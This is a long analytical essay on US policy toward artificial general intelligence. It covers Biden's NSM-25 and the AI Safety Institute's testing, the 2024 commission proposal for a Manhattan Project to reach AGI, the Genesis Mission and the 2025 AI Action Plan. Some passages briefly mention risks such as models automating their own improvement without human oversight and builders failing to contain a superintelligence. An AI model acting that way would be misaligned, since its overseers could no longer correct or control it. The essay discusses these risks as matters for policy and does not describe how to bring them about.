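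Either way, companies could decide how well to guard their models. The government treated the weights of frontier models as a target for foreign intelligence services, but it gave the laboratories that held them warnings and advice rather than a minimum security standard. Officials who believed that the weights might decide the contest with China would probably have wanted at least some rules about who could copy them.

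### The AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the executive order. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that Biden had asked to write guidelines on testing. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their new models before and after release.

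In NSM-25, Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers and the leader of its unclassified safety testing. He gave it 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover four abilities in particular:

- helping with cyberattacks
- speeding up work on biological or chemical weapons
- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously
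- automating the development of other models that could do these things

The last item is notable because arguments that one developer could pull far ahead of the rest usually start from a model that builds more capable models. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The White House had put a narrow version of the problem on a federal test list two years earlier. It treated the problem as a threat to national security and did not suggest that the United States might gain an advantage by getting there first.

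Other agencies would handle the classified testing. Within 120 days, the National Security Agency was to develop the capacity to test models' ability to help with cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for their knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons. The institute would also recommend ways to measure models' abilities in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and report to the president at least once a year.

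| Subject | What Biden ordered agencies to do in NSM-25 | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Buy and share general-purpose AI, and manage its risks | Nothing, unless they wanted the contracts |
| Espionage | Review intelligence priorities and find weak points in the supply chain | Nothing new |
| Testing | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | Nothing, unless they agreed to take part |
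| A dangerous result | Tell the developer and recommend changes | Nothing |

The right-hand column reflects the limits of the law as much as the drafters' wishes. A national security memorandum directs agencies, and Congress had passed no law requiring companies to submit to testing. Voluntary testing worked while companies were willing, and by the time Biden left office, the institute and its British counterpart had published results for one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. But a company that was falling behind its competitors, or had made a discovery it wanted to hide, could refuse testing without breaking any rule in the memorandum.

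### What Sullivan and Buchanan expected

Sullivan was franker than the memorandum about how much officials did not know. He said he had spent four years asking scientists and company heads what would happen next, and had heard very different answers. Some expected AI to keep improving exponentially and to build on itself, "well within this decade". If they were right, he thought, the country could be close to one of the most significant technological shifts in history. Others believed that progress had slowed or soon would, and that the hard part would be applying the AI that already existed.

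He did not choose between them, and saw his job as preparing the government for "every scenario along the spectrum". This explains much of NSM-25. More electricity, better counter-intelligence, quicker purchasing and some capacity to test models are useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or never. A laboratory under government control, or an emergency programme to reach AGI first, would make sense only if the first group of experts were right.

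This approach is flawed because the scenarios do not carry equal stakes. If Sullivan had thought there was even a one-in-five chance of a technology that would permanently settle the rivalry with China, that possibility should have dominated the plan, and readiness for a plateau would have been a minor concern. He never offered a probability. He warned instead that China might deploy AI faster, in which case leading the world in models would not be enough to win. The United States, he said, could have the best team but "lose because we didn't put it on the field". Mitre later drew much the same lesson from the history of military innovation.

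Sullivan did not mention AGI. His strongest claim about AI's importance was that probably "no other technology" would be more critical to national security in the years ahead.

Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI in the White House, spoke more directly after he left. In March 2025 Ezra Klein interviewed him for The New York Times under the headline *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. Buchanan said the Biden team had been "building a foundation" for something that would not arrive during its time in office but that the next administration would have to address for the sake of national security and the economy.

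Klein found this frustrating. He asked why the government had done so little if perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was two or three years away. Everything was voluntary, he said, and the government had asked companies only for safety data. Buchanan replied that officials should understand what they are doing before they act. He thought someone could consistently believe that AGI was coming soon and have no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for export controls on chips, which he thought were clearly worth having early and would gain time. The AI Safety Institute, he said, was meant to give the next team a starting point.

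Readers who discussed the interview on LessWrong were less forgiving. One argued that the government could not have understood what it was hearing, because people who believed the companies' forecasts would have wanted to nationalise or ban the work at once. That conclusion is too hasty, because officials may see that something is coming and still have no policy they trust, particularly when Congress would have to pass it. Vannevar Bush also waited for a credible design and a date before he pressed for an atomic bomb. Another reader was closer to the truth, and thought that "the government" was too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated, although some people and teams within it might.

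Biden's advisers probably expected AGI sooner than their written policy indicated. NSM-25 contains only a cautious sentence about AI becoming more general, but five months later one of the advisers, Buchanan, told a newspaper that the team had been preparing for AGI. The interview is weaker evidence than its headline suggests, because Buchanan was speaking after the fact, when he had some reason to present modest measures as the first stage of a larger plan. He had also seen new results since Biden signed the memorandum in October. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, which did much better than its predecessors at difficult mathematics and coding, and many people brought their forecasts forward. It is hard to know how much of what he believed in March he had already believed in October.

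There is less sign of a gap on whether AGI would be decisive. In the exchanges with Klein about what the government should do, Buchanan treated AGI as very important to security and prosperity, but he did not argue there that the first country to have it would gain a lead that China could never close. Officials who held that view would also have found it awkward to promise, as Biden did in the executive order, that AI should benefit "the whole world", and to promote safety principles with competitors. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, as Sullivan noted, but the talks alone prove little because governments also negotiate over weapons they consider decisive.

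### The five tests

Biden's directives fail the first test, since they neither name AGI nor describe it plainly. Whether they pass the second is harder to judge. The AI Safety Institute was assigned to measure general reasoning and test whether models could automate the development of dangerous models, and this work does study the abilities that would lead to AGI. But nobody was assigned to study how the balance of power would change if a company or a rival state built AGI.

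The Biden administration gave AI as a whole high priority. Biden claimed "the highest urgency" for governing it, and Sullivan could think of no technology that mattered more. But this priority covered everything from discrimination in hiring to the protection of model weights, so it is little evidence of how the government ranked AGI. The directives do not meet the fourth test at all, despite the phrase about a decisive edge.

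Funding is the clearest evidence of how committed the government was. NSM-25 came with no money of its own, and Sullivan used part of his speech to ask Congress to fund it. He complained that federal spending on non-defence research had declined significantly that year, and that Congress had still not funded the scientific half of the CHIPS and Science Act. The government did use its legal powers to require reports from companies and restrict chip sales. These steps are consistent with wanting to know what was coming and to slow China down, but they would have been a small response if the government had believed the contest was about to be settled.

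### How long the directives lasted

Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the presidential election and 88 days before he left office. The 90-day review of intelligence priorities was due on 22 January 2025, two days into his successor's term, and the deadline for testing two frontier models was in April. The working groups were almost the only part that his own officials had to finish, so the memorandum was largely a foundation for the next team, as Buchanan had remarked.

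President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The duty to report models above 10²⁶ operations ended after less than fifteen months. In another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order, and to write an action plan for putting American dominance in AI first.

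NSM-25 was subject to that review because Biden had issued it to carry out a section of the revoked order. But it outlasted the order by well over a year, until Trump replaced it in June 2026 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11.

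## AGI as a prize to race for: the 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation on its list, and it came less than four weeks after Biden issued a memorandum that avoided the term AGI.

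Party leaders in Congress appoint the commission's twelve members, who report each year on what trade with China means for national security. All twelve voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. The AGI programme was listed first among the ten, ahead of recommendations on import duties, export controls and American investment in Chinese companies.

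### What the commission asked for

The full recommendation, in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), takes up less than half a page. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first standard but not the second, which is closer to what researchers usually call superintelligence. The difference matters for a crash programme because someone has to decide when the contractors have delivered. The builders of the atomic bomb settled that question with one test explosion in New Mexico.

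The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress usually provides funds a year at a time, but a company that must build a data centre and its power supply before training anything would want a longer commitment. The commissioners did not suggest a sum. Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that they gave no specific investment strategies. They also did not say who would own the finished system, or how its builders would control it and protect it from theft.

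The commission's other request was for a "DX" rating for items in what it called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The government uses the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, under rules called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Orders under these rules are rated DO or DX. Suppliers must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders before both. With few exceptions they cannot refuse a rated order, and they must pass the rating on to their own suppliers, so the valves for a submarine get the same priority as the submarine. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defence can grant a DX rating. They have kept it for a handful of programmes, such as nuclear missiles and, during the Iraq war, vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. The DX rating is the nearest modern equivalent of the AAA rating that General Groves wanted in 1942.

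Suppose a factory can make 100 large transformers a year and has orders for 150: 80 with a DX rating for data centres, 40 with a DO rating for military bases, and 30 from electricity companies. It must make the 80 first, which leaves 20 for the bases and none for the electricity companies. A DX rating moves orders up the queue by pushing other customers back, but it provides no funding. MeriTalk, a news site for government technology buyers, was therefore only half right when it described the rating as giving AI programmes "top funding and resources".

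The rating would also do less for chips than for transformers. The commission itself noted that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. An American priority rating does not bind a factory in Taiwan. And if every leading AI company held a DX rating for the same chips, they would again be competing with one another.

### Who wanted it

Michael Kuiken, a commissioner who had been national security adviser to the Democratic leader in the Senate, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea to his colleagues. Its best-known public advocate was Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the head of Palantir, a software company that sells to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift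 the global balance of power. Trump later made him an under secretary of state.

Kuiken described a less drastic programme than the name "Manhattan Project" suggested. He told Axios that it would have to run through contracts with AI companies, that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry, and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch.

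### The evidence in the report

The commissioners wrote 27 pages about AI in their technology chapter without using the term AGI, which appears only in their recommendation. Most of what they wrote about the state of the competition was reassuring for Americans.

| Measure | What the commission reported in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Mass production of the most advanced logic chips | China about five years behind |
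| Generative AI models | Chinese companies at least one year behind, by one set of interviews, or at least two, according to Alibaba's chairman |
| Share of the world cloud market | 67% for three American companies, about 8% for three Chinese ones |
| Where the top 2% of AI researchers worked in 2022 | 57% in the United States, 12% in China |
| Where they worked in 2019 | 65% in the United States, less than 3% in China |
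| Published AI research articles | 575,258 from China, 359,415 from the United States |

The figures on researchers show China catching up fast, and some analysts quoted in the chapter thought that two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 by June 2024. But catching up in AI is different from having an AGI programme. The commission described Beijing's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its chip subsidies, its state-run data exchanges and its army's purchases. In one sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to involve AI directly, most often for autonomous vehicles. The commission also thought that censorship might hold Chinese models back and that China was struggling to spread AI through its universities and industries.

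Errors in the draft suggest that nobody who worked on AI read it closely. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company, and wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes don't mean the commission was wrong about the importance of AGI. The lack of evidence on Chinese intentions is harder to excuse, since Helberg presented those intentions to the press as fact. He may have had evidence that was not published, because the commission received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex. But the examples it gave of briefing topics were subjects like Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese overhead surveillance.

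### The argument it needed

The commissioners never set out their reasoning, so it has to be pieced together from the recommendation and from what Kuiken and Helberg said about it. The case for a crash programme seems to need four claims:

- AGI is near enough to justify starting now.
- The first country to have it gains a decisive advantage.
- China is racing for it.
- A state programme would get the United States there sooner than its companies would on their own.

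A reader who thought each of the four claims was 70% likely, and independent of the others, would put the chance that all four are true at 24%. That might still justify the commissioners' recommendation, given what they thought was at stake, but it is low enough that the weakest claims are worth identifying.

### Was AGI near?

The commission gave no date for AGI. Kuiken said only that it seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed". A sceptic could object that Vannevar Bush pressed for the atomic bomb only after he had estimates of how much material it would need, what it would cost and when it could be ready, and that the commission had no such estimates for AGI.

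However, developers did have a rough recipe. For several years, models trained with more computation had become more capable in fairly predictable ways, and OpenAI's o3 extended the trend a month after the commission reported. Power stations and data centres also take years to build, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The commissioners had not argued for their claim, but it looked far stronger two years later. It was easier to defend for a system that matches people than for one that beats the best of them at everything, and their definition included both.

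### The value of coming first

In the opening summary of its technology chapter, the commission wrote that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". This covered every technology in the chapter, including batteries, where the commission judged China to be well ahead already, so tipping the balance did not mean ending the contest. Kuiken thought it "critical" for the United States to be the first mover in AGI, and Helberg spoke of what first movers can "often" do. Neither explained why a rival who came second could not recover, so even the recommendation for a Manhattan Project fell short of calling AGI decisive.

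Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, rejected the idea outright. Matt Chessen was a former diplomat working at RAND, and Craig Martell had been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They called the belief that AGI would be a wonder weapon "dangerous and misguided", and thought the Manhattan Project comparison had encouraged it. They expected AGI to be a general-purpose technology that would most benefit the country that applied it best. They also thought it was too late to restrict the knowledge, because the methods behind current models had been spreading around the world since 2017.

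Unlike electricity, an AGI that could do AI research might speed up the development of its own successors, so its owner's lead could grow instead of fading. This is a serious argument, but faster research alone would not necessarily make the lead permanent. Suppose China is one year behind, and AGI makes research five times faster. American developers would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before China had its own AGI. Chinese research would then speed up too, and China would reach each later stage about a year after the United States. The gap in ability would be enormous, and might keep growing if progress kept accelerating, but the gap in time would still be a year. To make the lead permanent, the United States would have to use that year to stop China from following, and the commission did not say how it might do that.

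The atomic bomb is not an encouraging precedent, because the United States won that race but held its monopoly for only four years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was a close copy. Some later work has treated the outcome of AGI as open. For example, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how either the United States or China might gain or lose power through it.

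### China's intentions

Helberg's claim that China was racing for AGI has the least support of the four. The 2017 plan the commission cited is about industrial leadership. One of its targets is a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030, or roughly $138 billion at the exchange rate the commission used. That is an odd target for a government that expected to build a machine able to do most human work.

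Some Chinese companies did want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had named it as his company's goal in 2023, and the head of Alibaba said much the same in February 2025. But these were companies' ambitions, and American companies had them too. *China is running multiple AI races*, from Brookings, another Washington think tank, found that limits on the industry and Beijing's priorities had pushed Chinese developers to race for other kinds of progress. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy to make the rest of the world dependent on them. The committee compared them with Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, although another House committee had called it a direct threat to American networks in 2012. The Homeland Security Committee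 also warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss. These are serious security risks, but China could create them without trying to build AGI. The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

Kuiken had a better argument than Helberg's, and it did not depend on knowing China's plans. He told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Two months after the report came out, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that trailed the American frontier by much less than one or two years. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

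Planning for surprise is sensible, but it can justify almost any programme, since no evidence counts against it. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" and supported a large build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The Manhattan Project was partly a race against Germany, but American investigators who captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Roosevelt could not have known that in 1942, and few people think he was wrong to go ahead. But Germany was already at war with the United States, so the project could not provoke it into a race. A public American programme to beat China to AGI might provoke China into one.

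### What a state programme would add

The wartime Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $34 billion in 2025 prices. About 84% of that went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, and Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Nearly 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak in June 1944, about two-thirds of them in construction.

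Groves did not know which way of making bomb material would work, so he paid for several at once. Oak Ridge used three methods to separate uranium, while the reactors at Hanford made plutonium. Los Alamos then designed two kinds of bomb, which proved useful because the simpler design did not work with plutonium. Companies built and ran most of the plants, and DuPont took on Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the government owned the plants, the material and the bombs, and it was the only customer.

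Kuiken was therefore right that the Manhattan Project ran on contracts, but the comparison overlooks that no company would have built Oak Ridge without the government, because nobody could sell what it made. By 2024, AI companies already had customers, investors and several competing approaches to AGI, and they were spending on a scale that few governments could match. They lacked land, power, permits and protection from foreign spies. The government can supply all of these without owning the result, and a DX rating would have helped companies get power equipment. The commission's plan is therefore more plausible as a way to remove bottlenecks than as a Manhattan Project.

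Chessen and Martell doubted that such a race would favour the United States. More computation needs more electricity, and they thought China was better at building power projects. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. China could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But the United States would face the same electricity shortage without a government programme, so the shortage is more a reason to build power stations than a reason to leave the work to companies.

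Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, took the idea of a national project more seriously than most of its critics did. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they asked AI researchers, data-centre specialists and former intelligence and special-forces officers what such a project would need. They concluded that American laboratories and data centres could not keep out Chinese spies or saboteurs. By their estimate, one kind of attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for months. Many data-centre components come from China, and security is difficult to add once a building is finished. If they were right, a programme that only gave the companies more money would speed up China's work along with America's.

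Their findings can also support a larger role for the state, since no company can defend itself alone against a foreign intelligence service. But tight security would slow a programme down, and the commission asked only for speed. Strict vetting would exclude many of the researchers who build frontier models, a large share of whom were born abroad, and a secure supply chain would take years to create.

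The Harrises raised two further problems that have no good parallel in 1942. The builders of a superintelligence might fail to contain it, and a few officials who did control one might escape the checks that normally limit a government. When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one, though he accepted that there were risks to confront along the way. He did not say whether anyone could control AGI, and a faster race leaves less time to find out.

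### The Apollo alternative

Chessen and Martell also wanted a national programme, but one modelled on the Apollo moon programme. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. That share fits the Manhattan Project's most expensive year better than its average, since the project cost $1.9 billion over the three and a half years from mid-1942, or about 0.26% of GDP over that period.

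They cared most about the difference in openness. The Manhattan Project was secret and military, with a single use in view, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced guidance and propulsion technology that both civilians and the armed forces could use. They feared that a secret AGI project would destroy public trust, and gave nuclear power as a warning. It had caused eleven deaths in the United States in seventy years, they wrote, but the public associated it with bombs and feared radiation. (The cost of building reactors probably mattered at least as much.)

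Their programme would do several things that the commission did not mention:

- Teach people and small businesses to use AI, through something like the advisory services that government provides to farmers.
- Pay for research into approaches that companies neglect, in case China succeeds with one of them.
- Test models for safety and protect them from theft.
- Build a national store of data, including records of how experts solve difficult problems.
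- Expand the supply of electricity, particularly from nuclear fission.
- Present the work abroad as peaceful science, to lower the risk of a militarised race.

Most of this would be useful whether or not AGI arrives soon. But it answers the commission only if Chessen and Martell are right that AGI will be a general-purpose technology. If the first country to build AGI gained a permanent lead, a public programme that spread the methods widely would be a poor way to win. Apollo is also a slightly awkward model for avoiding a race, since President Kennedy chose the moon largely because he thought the United States could get there before the Soviet Union.

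### What became of the recommendation

Congress did not create the programme. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still taking their report around Capitol Hill, and members of Congress were busy with a budget bill. The closest Congress came was a much smaller step in the defence act of December 2025, which instructed the Pentagon to study AGI.

Congress did act on other items from the same list. In July 2025 it repealed the rule that let parcels worth less than $800 into the country duty-free, effective 2027, and the December defence act limited American investment in Chinese technology. Both ideas were older than the commission's report and had supporters elsewhere. Members were clearly willing to pass measures against China that the commission favoured, but they did not pass its first choice. The likely reasons are that it would be expensive, that there was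 no cost figure to debate, and that private companies were already doing the work.

The commission had put AGI at the top of its list in 2024, but a year later it gave priority to other things. Its 2025 report contained 28 recommendations, according to ANSI's *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025). This time the national technology programme that drew attention was for quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quoted the commission's view that "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy.

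By August 2026 Kuiken, now vice chair, had a new priority, a national data strategy. He called it the commission's most important recommendation in an interview reported by 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story. The commissioners had concluded that American companies had largely used up the open internet as training material, while China was systematically collecting data from factories and other places that no one can copy from the web. They thought this might give China an advantage in robots. This advantage would build up gradually, and the United States could work to match it, so this view is closer to the 2021 commission's thinking than to the idea of a race for one invention.

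The annual report followed on 18 November 2026 with 30 recommendations, ten of them key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology "from Wafer to Weights", but none of its ten chapter titles mentions AGI. The commissioners were still worried about Chinese AI, perhaps more than before, but they now seemed to see the contest as one over supply chains and dependence.

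### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The order does not mention AGI. Under it, the Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, must build a computing platform on which scientists can train models on federal research data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

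| | Manhattan Project | The commission's 2024 proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build an atomic bomb before Germany | Acquire AGI before China | Use AI to speed up scientific research |
| Money | About $1.9 billion by the end of 1945; around 0.4% of GDP in the peak year | No figure | None in the order; just over $320 million in the first funding announcement |
| Workforce | Nearly 130,000 people at the peak | Staff of AI, cloud and data-centre companies | Mainly existing staff of 17 national laboratories, with company partners |
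| Control | The Army directed it, and the government owned the plants and bombs | Contracts with companies; ownership left open | The Department of Energy runs the platform; companies keep their own models |
| Secrecy | Most workers and nearly all members of Congress did not know its purpose | Left open | Announced in public, with limits on access to sensitive data |

Genesis and the Manhattan Project differ most in funding. The first Genesis funding that the Department of Energy announced, in December 2025, was about 0.001% of GDP, while the Manhattan Project took nearly 400 times that share in its peak year. Even if its funding later grew tenfold, Genesis would be a modest science programme by that standard. It could still be worthwhile, since faster research in fusion or materials would be worth almost any price, and the laboratories already owned some of the world's largest supercomputers.

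Genesis also depends on the companies in a way that Groves would not have accepted. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which would provide models and computing. All three companies were trying to build AGI, and the order gave the government no share in any AGI they built.

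## AI as economic and industrial dominance: the 2025 AI Action Plan

President Trump set the aim of his AI policy on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's order. His Executive Order 14179, which fills less than two pages of the Federal Register, commits the government "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not define dominance, and it takes its definition of AI from an existing statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. That definition would cover an AGI as well as a program that recommends films, whereas Biden's drafters had at least tried to separate the most capable models from the rest.

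Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan, and they published it on 23 July, a day after the deadline. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office; David Sacks, a technology investor serving as special adviser on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and national security adviser. The main staff writer was Dean Ball, a policy analyst who spent five months in the White House, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him on its podcast after he left.

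### What winning meant

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio opened the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. They wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means chips, data centres, models and applications, and the companies that make them and the customers who use them. So the winner is the country that has the biggest AI industry and makes the products other countries build on.

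The AI Action Plan added that America had won the space race and had to win this one too. The 2021 commission had rejected that comparison, which also fits poorly with the idea of a decisive asset, because the Soviet Union lost the race to the moon and much prestige but kept its missiles and went on launching satellites and space stations for another two decades.

The three also expected AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", though any country that adopted AI well could share in most of those benefits. The strongest language is Trump's own, in a quotation printed before the table of contents. He wrote that breakthroughs in fields like AI could "reshape the global balance of power", and that the United States needed "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He was describing technology in general, with AI as his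 example, and he gave no reason why a rival could not challenge that dominance later.

### The three pillars

The plan's first pillar is innovation. The White House wanted America to have the world's most powerful AI systems, but most of this pillar is about getting people to use them. Officials were to look for regulations that slowed AI down, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send federal AI money. They were also to encourage open-weight models, which businesses and universities abroad might adopt as standards, and to let companies try new tools under relaxed rules. The White House thought AI was held back mainly by slow adoption in large organisations, such as hospitals, and not necessarily by a shortage of good models.

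The Action Plan also promised that AI would help Americans by "complementing their work" instead of replacing it. That promise would be very hard to keep if anyone built an AGI. The plan later hedged by asking the Labor Department to prepare for a range of possible effects on jobs and to retrain people displaced by AI.

Infrastructure is the plan's second pillar, under the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The White House wrote that American electricity capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China had rapidly expanded its grid. The plan proposed to exempt many data centres from detailed environmental review, open federal land to them, stop power stations from closing early, connect new nuclear and geothermal plants, and train more electricians. Most of these measures address bottlenecks that the Manhattan Project proposed by the China commission would also have faced. The White House hoped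 to remove them by easing permitting, and did not ask for a priority rating or a crash programme.

Under the third pillar, the government would help companies export the "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to any country willing to join an American alliance, so that those countries would not buy from China instead. It would also tighten controls on exports to adversaries, including by checking where advanced chips end up and placing new limits on parts for chipmaking machines.

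On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three orders to carry out parts of it, covering exports, data centre permits and political bias in the AI that agencies buy. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations by the summer of 2026, although much of the work on energy, infrastructure, procurement and exports was still under way.

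### Provisions for very capable systems

A handful of the recommendations would matter much more in a world with AGI than in one without it.

| Subject | What the White House proposed | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Test them, with their developers, for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | The most powerful systems may soon pose new security risks |
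| Secure data centres | Write technical standards for sites that can resist the most capable states | AI will probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data |
| Interpretability and control | Start a research programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | Developers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes it hard to rely on where lives are at stake |
| Foreign frontier projects | Collect intelligence on them and share it among agencies | Some may affect national security |
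| Computing in an emergency | Agree priority access with cloud companies in advance | The armed forces would need it in a major conflict |
| Theft | Help developers guard against hackers and insiders | American leadership depends on protecting the technology |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for Biden's AI Safety Institute, would do most of the testing. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) was particularly pleased with this part of the plan. It continued much of what Biden had ordered in NSM-25, and participation remained voluntary for companies.

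The White House justified the tests by writing that the risks in American models were "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries would have in the near future. This is a sensible reason to test them, but it also means that officials expected rivals to reach the same capabilities fairly soon, which is hard to reconcile with a decisive lead.

The plan does not use the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". AEI, a Washington think tank, published a commentary calling the plan "conspicuously silent" on both AGI and superintelligence. Congressional Democrats mentioned AGI once in their statement attacking the plan.

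### A race for customers

Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, gave the clearest account of how the administration would judge whether it was winning the AI race. He said in September 2025 that the race covered chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). One way to measure market share might be to count tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, though nobody has a good count for Chinese systems.

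Suppose American systems process 80% of the world's tokens and Chinese systems 20%. By Krishnan's metric, the United States is winning comfortably. If a Chinese laboratory then builds the first AGI and keeps it for its own research, those shares do not change, at least for a while, so they are the wrong measure for anyone who thinks AGI would be decisive.

The two ideas also lead to different policies. A government that wants market share should sell as widely as it can, since every foreign customer makes the American ecosystem bigger, while one that expects a decisive capability should be more selective about its customers. Krishnan's metric helps explain why the Trump administration was more willing than Biden's to sell chips to China.

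Rivals can also overcome a market lead. Nokia made about half of the smartphones sold in 2007, and six years later it agreed to sell its phone business to Microsoft. Standards can last longer, because developers who have written software for one company's chips are reluctant to rewrite it for another's. But China had been paying to develop its own chips for years.

The two races overlap, because revenue pays for research and data centres built to serve customers can also train models. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 could therefore have supported nearly all of the second pillar, but would have found little in the plan about what to do when AGI arrived.

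### What the officials believed

Vice President JD Vance was the first of them to speak. The Action Plan quotes his February 2025 speech in Paris, where he warned that heavy regulation would paralyse "one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". That warning had little to do with AGI. But in May he told The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Asked about a pause, he worried that China would not join one and that Americans might end up subject to Chinese AI. He had at least encountered the idea of a decisive lead in AI, and he took the prospect of a Chinese lead seriously enough to use it as an argument.

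On 9 August 2025, seventeen days after the plan came out and two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". *David Sacks is correct* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) reprinted the whole post. The people he called doomers had predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself and leave the others far behind. Sacks wrote that the leading models instead had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that each model was developing its own strengths. He also wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building" and that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

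The main point of Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) was that one dominant model now looked far-fetched. Sacks agreed and thought this was good for the country. Five American companies were competing hard, and he feared that a single winner would merge its power with the state's and use it for censorship. On that view, a Manhattan Project for AGI would itself be dangerous.

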